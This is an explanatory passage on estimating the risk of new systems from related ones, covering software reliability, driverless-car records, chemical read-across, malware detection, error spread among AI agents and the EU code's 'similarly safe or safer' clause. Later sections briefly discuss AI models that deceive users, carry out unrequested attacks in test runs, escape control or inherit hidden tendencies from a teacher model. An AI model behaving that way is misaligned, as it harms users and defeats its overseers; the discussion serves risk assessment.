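When t equals T, this probability is one half, so a program that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. For the most critical systems on passenger aircraft, designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the software would first need a billion hours of testing without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century, and the test would have to start again whenever someone changed the program.

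An assessor who starts with a more favourable prior can reach a stronger conclusion from a shorter test. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that she would have to be almost convinced of that conclusion before the test began. Her confidence would come mainly from other evidence, such as the quality of the design process or the record of earlier products, and they doubted that this evidence could justify such an extreme claim.

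### Assuming the worst prior

Few engineers can defend an exact prior distribution, but many could defend a single statement about one. An engineer might be 90% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 0.01% per use, for example because nine in ten comparable systems have been that reliable. **Conservative Bayesian inference**, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, uses only such statements. It updates every prior consistent with them using the test results, then reports the highest resulting estimate of risk.

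Before any tests, the worst prior has a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 10% chance that the system always fails, which gives an estimated risk of about 10%. A single clean use rules out a system that always fails, so the worst prior must then put the remaining 10% on a lower rate. The rate that raises the estimated risk most is low enough to remain plausible after the clean record but high enough to add noticeably to the risk. After 1,000 clean uses, that rate is about 0.11%.

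| Clean uses | Worst-case estimate of risk per use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% |

Even a short test removes most of the engineer's 10% doubt. But the estimate never falls below 0.01%, however long the test, because her statement allows for a system that fails at exactly this rate. To justify a lower estimate, she would need to defend a further claim, such as that the system has a 50% chance of containing no faults.

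The worst prior changes with the length of the test, and nobody has to hold it. The method gives an upper limit on the risk estimate that a person with the stated beliefs could reach, and that limit is only as reliable as the beliefs. If the engineer's 90% should have been 50%, the worst-case estimate after 100 clean uses would be about six times as high.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

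In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, assuming it was about the same as for human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish, before the cars went on sale, whether they were safe.

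Driverless mileage has since grown much faster than a fleet of 100 cars would allow. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. That nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's first target of 275 million miles, which assumes no deaths. But Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 when a speeding car ran into stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. If deaths are counted regardless of fault, as they are in the human figure, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's record is therefore too short to show that its death rate is below the national average.

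The evidence is far stronger for less severe crashes, which are much more common. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. With 185 crashes, the typical chance error in Waymo's rate is only about 7%, so luck cannot explain the difference. The company also reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death.

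Waymo's estimated reduction in serious crashes has remained large as its record has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. By March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, the reduction was 94%, according to Quartz (2026). The two results are not independent, because the later total includes the earlier miles.

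The comparison depends heavily on choosing the right class of human drivers. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, which is fairer than using a national average that includes rural roads and motorways. Quartz reports that analysts have raised two limitations: the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and the most catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although it reports its crashes to federal safety authorities and some of its research has passed peer review.

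Even a long record covers only particular cars in particular places. Waymo's total of 270 million miles comes from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and combines miles driven with successive versions of the software. In July 2026 the company said it would soon start driving without a human in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and was testing a new vehicle with a specialist on board. For a new car in a new city, the total is a class average, because that car has no record of its own yet.

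## Inferring a missing risk from related systems

A new driverless car shares its design and software with cars that have already driven millions of miles. An analyst can use the records of these related systems to improve on the class average. How far she should move her estimate from that average depends on how strongly the accident rates of related systems are correlated.

### Two related systems

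Suppose that machines of a certain class fail on 2% of their jobs on average, and that a factory has just bought one that has never run. The same supplier built another machine whose own rate is 5%. Past experience with many such pairs puts the correlation between their own rates at 0.6. The best estimate for the new machine is

estimate = average + correlation × (relative's rate − average)

= 2% + 0.6 × (5% − 2%) = 3.8%.

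To see why, write τ for the standard deviation of own rates in the class and ρ for the correlation. If the analyst moves her estimate a fraction b of the way from the average to the relative's rate, then

expected squared error = τ²(1 − 2bρ + b²).

This is smallest when b equals ρ, where it equals τ²(1 − ρ²). The remaining standard deviation is therefore √(1 − ρ²) times the original, or 80% of it when the correlation is 0.6.

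| Correlation | Estimate for the new machine | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 44% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% |

Data on a related system can change the risk estimate a lot without making it much more certain. At a correlation of 0.6, the estimate nearly doubles, but four fifths of the original uncertainty remains.

The formula assumes that both machines come from populations with the same average and the same spread. If the machines' own rates follow a joint normal distribution, it gives the exact posterior mean. Otherwise, like the credibility formula, it gives the best linear estimate, here based on the related machine's rate.

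It also assumes that the analyst knows the relative's own rate, but usually she has only a record of its failures. If the relative failed 10 times in 200 trials, and the class has k = 100, the record has a credibility weight of 200/(200 + 100) = 2/3. She should multiply the correlation by this weight, which gives an estimate of 2% + 0.6 × 2/3 × 3% = 3.2%.

Finally, she needs many pairs of machines to estimate the correlation. Chance makes their raw records less correlated than their own rates. If every record has a credibility weight of 2/3, a correlation of 0.6 between own rates will appear as 0.4 between records. She can use 0.4 directly for a relative with a record of that length, but if she also multiplies it by the credibility weight, she shrinks the estimate twice.

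### Types, versions and units

The correlation often comes from a family structure. Suppose a machine's rate is the sum of the class average, an effect of its type, an effect of its version and an effect specific to the unit. Types account for 30% of the variance between machines, versions for 30% and units for 40%. The correlation between two machines is then the share of the variance that comes from the effects they have in common. It is 0.6 for two units of the same version, 0.3 for units of different versions of one type, and zero for units of different types.

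Now the factory has two relatives of its new machine. Unit A is the same version and fails on 5% of jobs. Unit B is an older version of the same type and fails on 1%. The best weights for the two solve

w_A + 0.3 w_B = 0.6

0.3 w_A + w_B = 0.3,

which gives 0.56 for A and 0.13 for B. The estimate is 2% + 0.56 × 3% − 0.13 × 1%, or about 3.5%. On its own, B would have had a weight of 0.30. It loses more than half of this because A already provides most of the information that B could give about the type.

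Data on relatives can reduce the uncertainty only so far.

| What the factory knows exactly | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|
| The class average | 100% |
| The average for the type | 84% |
| The own rate of one unit of the same version | 80% |
| The average for the version | 63% |

Data on one unit of the same version are slightly more informative than complete knowledge of the type. If the version is new, no such units exist, and no amount of data on older versions will bring the figure below 84%. That limit assumes that the new version differs from the old ones by about as much as they differed from each other. A radical redesign, or an AI model trained in a new way, may differ by more.

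### Maps and family trees

Relatedness can also be a matter of degree. On a map, the correlation between the risks at two places might fall with distance as e^(−d/L), where d is the distance and a larger L means a slower fall. If L is 100 km, places 50 km apart have a correlation of about 0.6, and places 200 km apart about 0.14. The analyst solves equations like the pair above, one for each place with data. Data from two places right next to each other, both 50 km from the target, reduce the standard deviation of the target's risk to about 80% of its prior value, the same as data from one of them alone. If the two places are on opposite sides of the target, the standard deviation falls to 68%.

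A family tree of species works in a similar way. In the simplest model, a trait drifts at random along every branch, and the correlation between two species is the share of their history they spent as one lineage. If a group is 10 million years old and two of its species separated 4 million years ago, they shared the first 6 million years, so their correlation is 0.6. Biologists use similar reasoning to predict the status of species that nobody has studied.

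Besag, York and Mollié (1991), in *Bayesian Image Restoration, with Two Applications in Spatial Statistics*, developed a model for maps of disease. They worked with the logarithm of each district's relative risk, which is its risk divided by the overall risk, and split it into two parts:

log relative risk of district i = u_i + v_i.

The first part, u_i, is similar to the u values of neighbouring districts. Given those values, its mean is their average and its variance is κ/n_i, where n_i is the number of neighbours. The second part, v_i, is specific to the district and has variance λ. If a district has no data, its estimate is the average of its neighbours' u values. The estimate for a district with data also shrinks towards those of its neighbours, or towards the overall average if λ is the larger variance.

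Besag and colleagues applied the model to two sets of deaths in the 94 départements of mainland France between 1971 and 1978. For 2,588 women who died of thyroid cancer, they estimated the variances κ and λ at 0.129 and 0.011, so most of the variation followed a regional pattern. With these values, a département's relative risk would be uncertain by about 20% either way even if the risks in five neighbouring départements were known exactly. For 4,340 men who died of multiple myeloma, they estimated both variances at 0.009, and the risk was almost the same everywhere, except perhaps in Moselle.

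They then tested the method on artificial data by treating their estimated thyroid risks as the truth, generating random death counts from them and trying to recover the risks. The mean squared error was 5.1 for the raw rates and 1.4 for the model, and two more simulations gave similar results. The model's 80% intervals contained the true value in 81 of the 94 départements, so they were slightly wider than necessary. The test favours the model, though, because the "true" risks came from a map that the model had already smoothed. Every département also had its own deaths to count, about 28 on average, so the result measures how much neighbours' data improve an existing record and is weaker evidence of how well they could replace a missing one.

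Another example in the same paper does have missing records. Archaeologists had measured soil phosphate, a trace of past human activity, on a 16 by 16 grid in Laconia in Greece, and nine of the measurements were missing. The model makes each state of a cell, active or inactive, more probable the more of its neighbours are in that state:

P(state) ∝ exp(β × number of neighbours in that state).

With the final estimate of β, 1.04, an unmeasured cell with five active neighbours and three inactive ones has an 89% chance of being active. The first estimate, 0.36, would make it only 67%. Besag and colleagues re-estimated β from each new version of the map, and every version had already been smoothed, so some of the extra confidence may have come from the procedure instead of the soil. They call this way of estimating β "ad hoc".

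### Chemicals with no animal tests

Toxicologists have to assess many untested chemicals. In **read-across**, they estimate a chemical's toxicity from the known properties of similar chemicals. *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition* reports that read-across was the most common way for companies to avoid new animal tests under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, after the law's first deadlines in 2010 and 2013.

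Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, automated the procedure. Their software lists the structural features of each chemical and measures the similarity of two chemicals by dividing the number of features they share by the number that either has. If one has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 36, the similarity is 36/54, or 0.67. According to *The Exposome*, an account from the same research group, the software then takes three numbers for each of 74 properties: the chemical's own value, its closeness to the nearest chemical that has the property, and its closeness to the nearest that lacks it. A statistical model uses these 222 numbers to calculate a probability of hazard.

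The standard measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of toxic chemicals a method identifies and the share of harmless ones it correctly labels harmless. In cross-validation, where the model predicts the toxicity of chemicals left out of its training data, Luechtefeld and colleagues report 70–80% for simple versions and 80–95% for the full version across nine hazards. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* compares the model with repeated animal tests of the six most common types.

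| | Balanced accuracy | Toxic chemicals identified | Harmless chemicals cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the animal test | 81% | 69% | 93% |
| Model | 87% | 89% | 85% |

The last column follows from the other two. The model misses far fewer toxic chemicals than a repeat test, but produces about twice as many false alarms.

A model can predict the result of an animal test better than a repeat of the test can, because the repeat adds its own chance error, while a model averages over many chemicals. Suppose that each test independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is about 89%, two tests will agree 81% of the time, and a model that always gave the right answer would match a single test 89% of the time. A score of 87% is therefore possible on this rough calculation. The score still measures predictions about animals, and doesn't show that the model is better at predicting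 harm to people.

The claim that the method works for any chemical is harder to accept. Alves, Borba and colleagues (2018) challenged the paper in a letter, *Oy Vey!*, which quotes its statement that there were "no constraints on tested compounds". Luechtefeld, Marsh and Hartung (2018) replied in *Missing the Difference Between Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* that the critics had judged the method as if it were a traditional model of structure and activity. However, when cross-validation leaves out one chemical, very similar chemicals may remain in the training data, whereas a truly new chemical may have none there. In *Modeling Chronic Toxicity*, Helma, Vorgrimmler and colleagues (2018) tested a different read-across program on the lowest doses that cause harm in long-term animal experiments. For chemicals similar to those in its database, the program's predictions varied no more than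 the experiments did. For less similar chemicals, the predictions were still better than guesses but had larger errors, and Helma and colleagues strongly recommend that a person inspect those predictions.

Regulators increasingly ask for a reason why two chemicals should behave alike. The European Chemicals Agency has published a framework for presenting read-across arguments, and the European Food Safety Authority issued guidance in 2025. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* compares the two and describes a change from individual expert judgment to more standardised methods. It also reports that chemicals with similar effects in laboratory cell tests often have more similar toxicity than chemicals grouped by structure alone. New Australian chemicals legislation includes the automated 2018 method, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

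### Neighbours that inform each other

In the examples with two or three machines, the analyst knew the relatives' rates. Often the relatives are uncertain too, and the estimate for each depends on the estimates for the others. **Belief propagation** is an algorithm for this situation. It treats each system as a node in a network and passes messages along the links. The message from node i to node j is

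m_ij(x_j) ∝ Σ φ_i(x_i) ψ(x_i, x_j) Π m_ki(x_i),

where the sum is over the possible states of i and the product is over all of i's neighbours k except j. Here φ_i is the prior for node i, and ψ is a table that gives more weight to pairs of states that tend to occur together. The posterior for a node is proportional to its prior multiplied by all the messages that reach it.

Suppose nobody has examined a computer file F, which has a 50% prior chance of being bad. Two computers, A and B, have a copy. Based on other evidence, A has a 90% chance of being "bad", meaning prone to infection, and B has a 30% chance. The table ψ is 0.8 when a file and a computer are in the same state and 0.2 when they differ.

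1. The message from A has 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for "F is bad" and 0.26 for "F is good".
2. The message from B has 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for "bad" and 0.62 for "good".
3. F's prior is even, so its chance of being bad is 0.74 × 0.38 / (0.74 × 0.38 + 0.26 × 0.62), or about 64%.
4. The reply to A leaves out A's own message and uses only B's. It has 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.43 for "A is bad" and 0.57 for "A is good", and lowers A's probability from 90% to 87%.
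5. The reply to B uses only A's message and raises B's probability from 30% to 44%.

Step 4 has to omit A's own message from the reply to A. Including it would have raised A's probability to 93% by counting A's own evidence twice.

The omission makes the answers exact in a network without loops, but in a loop, evidence can still return to its source by another route. Suppose that A, B and F are all linked to one another with the same table, that A has a 90% chance of being bad, and that there is no evidence about the other two. The correct probability for F is 82%. Belief propagation gives 86%, because it counts what reaches F through B as separate evidence. It also raises A to 95%, although there is no new evidence about A.

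Symantec, a computer security company, used a version of the algorithm to detect malicious software. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a network of 48 million computers and 903 million files, with 37 billion links between files and the computers that have them. The priors came from a score for each computer, the number of computers with a copy of each file, and experts' verdicts on known files. Chau and colleagues withheld a tenth of these verdicts to test the system. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the good files, it detected 84.9% of the malicious ones after one round and 87.1% after seven.

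These figures are for files found on at least four computers. For files on two or three, the system detected only 48%, because a slightly inaccurate score for one computer could change the result. About 850 million of the 903 million files had appeared on a single computer, so most files had hardly any neighbouring evidence. The published results begin after the first round, and the priors already included how common each file was, so the results don't show how much the links contributed.

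The version with messages in both directions worked badly. Passing the files' probabilities back to the computers changed the computers' probabilities too much, and the changes spread to other files. Chau and colleagues thought files were weaker evidence about computers than the original scores. Double counting around loops may also have contributed. They solved the problem by feeding the files' results into the formula for the computers' scores.

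In use at Symantec, the method raised the detection rate of the company's existing tools by 10 percentage points. A false alarm rate of 1% would be a problem for a tool used alone, because if one file in a hundred were malicious, more than half of the flagged files would be good. A later system, Aesop, linked files that often appear together on the same computers. *Guilt by Association* reports that Aesop detected 99.6% of malware with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, though on a different test.

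### Similarity and influence

Two pumps may both fail often because their bearings came from the same bad batch, or the second may overheat and fail because the first stopped. In both cases, a failure of the first pump raises the estimated risk of the second failing. The bad batch is a link of **similarity**, since the two pumps share a cause of failure. An engineer who replaces the first pump's bearing learns something about the second pump but doesn't make it any safer. The overheating is a link of **influence**, so preventing the first pump's failure also prevents some of the second's.

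Similarity links connect own rates, which an analyst can compare using records from different years and places. Influence links connect failures on the same occasion. For these, a common model is the **noisy-OR**, which assumes that a node fails if it fails by itself or if any upstream failure spreads to it:

risk of i = 1 − (1 − π_i) × Π (1 − t_ji × risk of j).

π_i is the node's risk of failing by itself, and t_ji is the probability that a failure of j spreads to i. If π_i is 2% and one upstream node fails 10% of the time, with a 50% chance of spreading, the risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%. A second upstream node like the first raises it to 11.6%. But the formula treats the two as independent. If both depend on the same power supply and always fail together, the risk is only 9.4%. Here a similarity between the upstream nodes changes what their influence adds up to.

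### Errors that spread between AI agents

Recent work applies influence links to multi-agent systems, in which several language models, each with its own role, work on a question and read each other's answers. One agent's error can therefore mislead the next. Two papers from 2026 estimate each agent's risk of error.

*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluProp, a method that estimates each agent's risk before any agent has answered. HalluProp compares each agent's role description with the question to obtain π, estimates t from the roles and the layout of the network, and applies the noisy-OR repeatedly. In tests on general knowledge, mathematics and medical questions with four language models, its average AUROC was 84.6%. AUROC is the probability that an agent that goes wrong gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't, and guessing gives 50%. With GPT-3.5-turbo,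 one of the four models, removing the influence links reduced the AUROC from 84.8% to 66.9%.

The test was easier than a real system would be in one respect. Lin and colleagues deliberately gave some agents vague, misleading or mismatched roles, and HalluProp uses the roles as input, so part of its success must come from recognising agents set up to fail. All four models came out in 2024 or earlier, so they were old by 2026.

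HalluProp can also count evidence twice because its formula doesn't leave out the recipient's own contribution. Suppose two agents read each other's answers, and each has a 10% risk of its own and a 50% chance of passing on an error. The correct risk for each is 14.5%. After three rounds of updates, which is about where HalluProp's accuracy levels off, the estimate is 17.4%. Training can partly compensate by lowering t. The problem would not show up in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

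Noisy-OR has another limitation, which is that an upstream error can never lower the estimate for the next agent. Real agents sometimes notice an error and correct it, or reject a correct answer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore estimate two effects for each exchange, one for a correct sender and one for a wrong sender. Their method, IE-Prop, reads the finished exchange and computes

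log-odds of error = own evidence + (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁,

where r is the sender's estimated risk, and δ₀ and δ₁ are the effects of a correct and a wrong sender. A negative δ₁ describes a receiver that corrects the sender's mistake. Suppose that the receiver's own evidence is −1 (a 27% risk), δ₀ is −0.5, δ₁ is 1.5 and r is 30%. The formula gives −0.9, or a risk of 29%. Averaging the two possible risks instead of their log-odds would give 31%, so the shortcut costs little here. The error grows when the two effects are far apart and the sender's state is very uncertain.

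Ganguly and colleagues tested systems of four agents built from small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Their main results cover school mathematics and medical questions in 54 combinations of network layout, dataset, model size and measure of the agents' uncertainty. The counts below compare the final agent's AUROC.

| Method compared with IE-Prop | Information used | Combinations in which IE-Prop scored higher |
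|---|---|---|
| Receiver-Text | The receiver's role, answer and uncertainty | 46 of 54 |
| Free Learner | The whole exchange, with one combined effect | 54 of 54 |
| PropUQ-MAS | Uncertainty passed on by a noisy-OR rule | 42 of 54 |

The average gain over Receiver-Text was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the exchange with the sender adds only a little to the receiver's own answer. In the systems where agents work one after another, carrying risk forward from earlier agents added 0.024 compared with using only the previous agent's own evidence. The 54 combinations are not independent tests, because three measures of uncertainty use the same conversations. On medical questions, the smallest model scored between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

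IE-Prop's advantage over PropUQ-MAS also disappears as the models get larger. With the 4-billion-parameter model, IE-Prop scored higher in only 9 of 18 combinations. Most practical systems use far larger models, so there is reason to doubt that using separate effects for right and wrong senders will help in those systems.

Ganguly and colleagues note that the effects they report are associations, not causes, so they can help someone decide which answers to check but don't show whether correcting one agent would make the next more reliable. Lin and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving the riskiest agent a more cautious role. Accuracy then averaged 67.6%, compared with 63.5% for the best of four other methods, all of which need the agents to run first. But a cautious role might help almost any agent, and none of the four comparisons gave that role to a randomly chosen agent.

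## Judging a new AI model by its predecessors and relatives

A new AI model has no operating record at release, but its developer usually has a long record for the model it replaces. The two may share training data, methods and safeguards, so the older model's risk is an obvious first estimate for the new one. A European Union rule allows companies to rely on this kind of comparison, within limits.

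### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The main concerns are that a model could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, manipulate large numbers of people, or escape human control. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers these risks, reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a **safe reference model**.

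A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk under these conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code takes this for granted with the company's own models, and with any other model for which the company has all the information a full assessment would need.
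3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference:

1. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company can disregard a small increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
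3. The company must know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous, and have no other reason to think that it is.

The code also requires a safety margin to allow for measurement errors and gaps in what the company knows about the reference.

| Normal duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the model as part of the full assessment | Not required for that risk |
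| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report on a top model every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's report, where needed | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed | Not required if all the company's models qualify |

The company still has to assess the model itself and send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the criteria. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do everything it had skipped.

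Although *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause", it doesn't let a company assume that each new flagship model is as safe as the last. A flagship normally scores higher than its predecessor and so fails the benchmark comparison. The clause is more useful for smaller models and minor updates.

The rule requires a company to measure the new model's capabilities. For tendencies, such as a readiness to deceive users, the company only has to be unaware of any important difference between the new model and the one it is compared with. A company that hasn't looked for a difference is unlikely to know of one. The safety margin should partly make up for this, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin has to be.

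The benchmark scores are also subject to chance. Suppose the reference model would answer 50% of an endless supply of test questions correctly and the new model 55%. If each model answers a separate random set of 200 questions, there is about a one in six chance that the new model will score no higher than the reference model. Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce this chance, and so would a longer test.

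Small differences could also add up. The code doesn't make clear whether a model that has skipped some duties under the rule can become the reference for the next one. If it can, and each of ten successive models scores one point higher than the last, the tenth will be ten points above the model that went through the full process. Medical devices in the United States have had this problem. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may have been cleared the same way. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of a recalled hip implant through dozens of earlier devices and more than five decades.

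Under the code, a serious incident involving a similar model can also oblige a company to update its own model's report, even if its own model has caused no harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, applies similar reasoning to biological weapons. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because these models might give dangerous help to non-experts. The template presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks is in the same risk category unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, shows otherwise.

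This presumption is easier to defend than an exemption based on the same scores. If the benchmarks overstate the danger, the company takes some unnecessary precautions, but a mistaken exemption could leave a dangerous model without independent testing.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers face a similar problem when they replace a safety-critical software system, such as the emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what it replaces. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako et al., 2020) analyzes how much an assessor can conclude about the new system from the old one's record when she is not certain that the new one is at least as good.

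Suppose the old system is known to fail on a share p of uses, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. If she is right, the new system's failure rate is at most p. If she is wrong, nothing she has assumed limits how much worse it is, so in the worst case it fails every time. Therefore

expected risk ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1.

If the old system fails on 0.1% of uses, this limit is 10.1% when she is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, and 1.1% when she is 99% confident. She would have to be about 99.9% confident to bring the limit down to 0.2%, twice the old rate. Even if she were certain, the limit would be 0.1%, because the new system could still fail as often as the old one.

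The assessor may also be unsure about the old system. The following limits, again from conservative Bayesian inference, apply if she is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.1% and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

| Uses of the new system without a failure | Highest possible risk estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

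As with a single system, a short test removes most of the doubt, but no amount of testing can lower the limit below the rate in the assessor's statement, which is 0.1% here.

She can get below this floor if she has reason to think the old system might never fail. If she gives this a 50% chance, the limit after 10,000 uses without a failure is about 0.004%. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* studies how the operating records of earlier, similar products could support such a belief. The belief may be realistic for a simple shutdown program, but it is much less realistic for a language model, which makes mistakes even on ordinary questions.

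### Why the old system's estimate can be too optimistic

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor's estimate can be too low once she starts testing if she uses her probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. This can happen even if she is certain that the new system is no worse, which may make that prior seem cautious.

For example, suppose the old system was equally likely to fail on 0.01% or 10% of uses, and the new system passes 100 tests. If the old distribution is used as the prior, the tests practically rule out the 10% rate, and the estimated risk falls to about 0.01%. But suppose the redesign would reduce a 10% failure rate to 1% and leave a 0.01% rate unchanged. The new system is then never worse than the old one, but a system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. The estimated risk is therefore about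 0.28%, roughly 27 times the estimate based on the old distribution.

Before the tests, the assessor should prefer the redesigned system, because its expected risk is 0.5% instead of 5%. But the improvement also makes a bad system harder to detect, so she can be less confident after the tests that the redesigned system is one of the good ones.

The table below shows the size of this effect in one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples. The old system's failure rate follows a beta distribution with α = 0.9 and β = 900, so its average is about 0.1%. The second column comes from the ordinary updating formula, and the other two give their worst-case results.

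| Clean uses of the new system | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case if certainly no worse | Worst case if 90% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047% | 0.050% | 0.065% |
| 10,000 | 0.008% | 0.014% | 0.024% |
| 100,000 | 0.0009% | 0.0026% | 0.011% |

After 100,000 uses without a failure, the supposedly cautious method gives an estimate about a third as high as the worst case, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. If she is only 90% sure, the worst-case estimate is about 13 times the ordinary one and can never fall below about 0.009%. It can't fall further because the old system had a 10% chance of having a risk that low or lower, and in the worst case her 10% doubt applies to exactly those possibilities.

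These are limits on what the assessor's beliefs justify, and a reasonable estimate may be much lower. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, found that more precise arguments for an improvement sometimes justify much greater confidence in the new system, and that similar-sounding beliefs can support very different claims.

A defensible value for c is harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real assessment that gave it a number. They suggest that 50% is a cautious choice after a programmer has fixed a bug, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. An added safety check might justify a higher figure, but the check could introduce a fault.

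A change of environment can also invalidate the old record. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused a guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 was faster and produced values that the unit's software couldn't handle, and its first flight ended in an explosion in 1996. AI models often move to new environments too, for example when a developer lets an existing chatbot run programs or send emails. The EU code lists access to new tools as a possible reason to update a model's report.

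### How well relatives predict an AI model

The best evidence that related AI models resemble each other concerns their capabilities. Nicolas Yax, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Stefano Palminteri (2024) built a family tree of language models in *PhyloLM*. They gave many models the same short pieces of text and recorded how each model continued them. Treating the texts like genes and the continuations like variants of a gene, they measured the similarity of two models with a formula from population genetics:

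similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²).

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to a given continuation of a given text, and the sums cover all the texts and continuations. For example, if there is one text with two possible continuations, a model that chooses them 80% and 20% of the time has a similarity of 0.94 to a model that chooses them 60% and 40%, but only 0.35 to one that chooses them 10% and 90%.

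Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The resulting trees largely matched the known relationships between models, and the distances helped predict benchmark scores. The method needs only a model's output, so an outside evaluator can use it even if the developer won't say how it trained the model.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) took a different approach in *Observational Scaling Laws*. They used about 100 public models to study how capabilities grow with the amount of computation used in training. In a simplified form, their model is

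capability = a + b × log(training computation),

where a and b differ between model families. A few small members of a family are enough to estimate its a and b, and the formula then predicts the capability of a larger one. A further S-shaped curve converts capability into a score on a particular task. Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps, from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

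These methods can predict a model's risk only when that risk depends closely on capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so those scores should be fairly easy to predict. However, a more capable model also tends to know more that would be useful for making weapons, and whether it will try to do harm is a separate question.

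A new model's rate of unrequested attacks could differ greatly from its predecessor's. Suppose the older model carries out an attack nobody requested in 5% of simulated test runs, and the newer one in 25%. Using the older model's rate as an estimate for the newer one would understate it by a factor of five. An analyst could use the correlation formula for related systems to judge how far to trust the older rate, but she would first need attack rates for many pairs of models.

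Models can also acquire hidden tendencies from their relatives. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The researchers did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the record of a close relative may be relevant even when an inspection of the training data finds nothing suspicious.

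### When fine-tuning breaks the link

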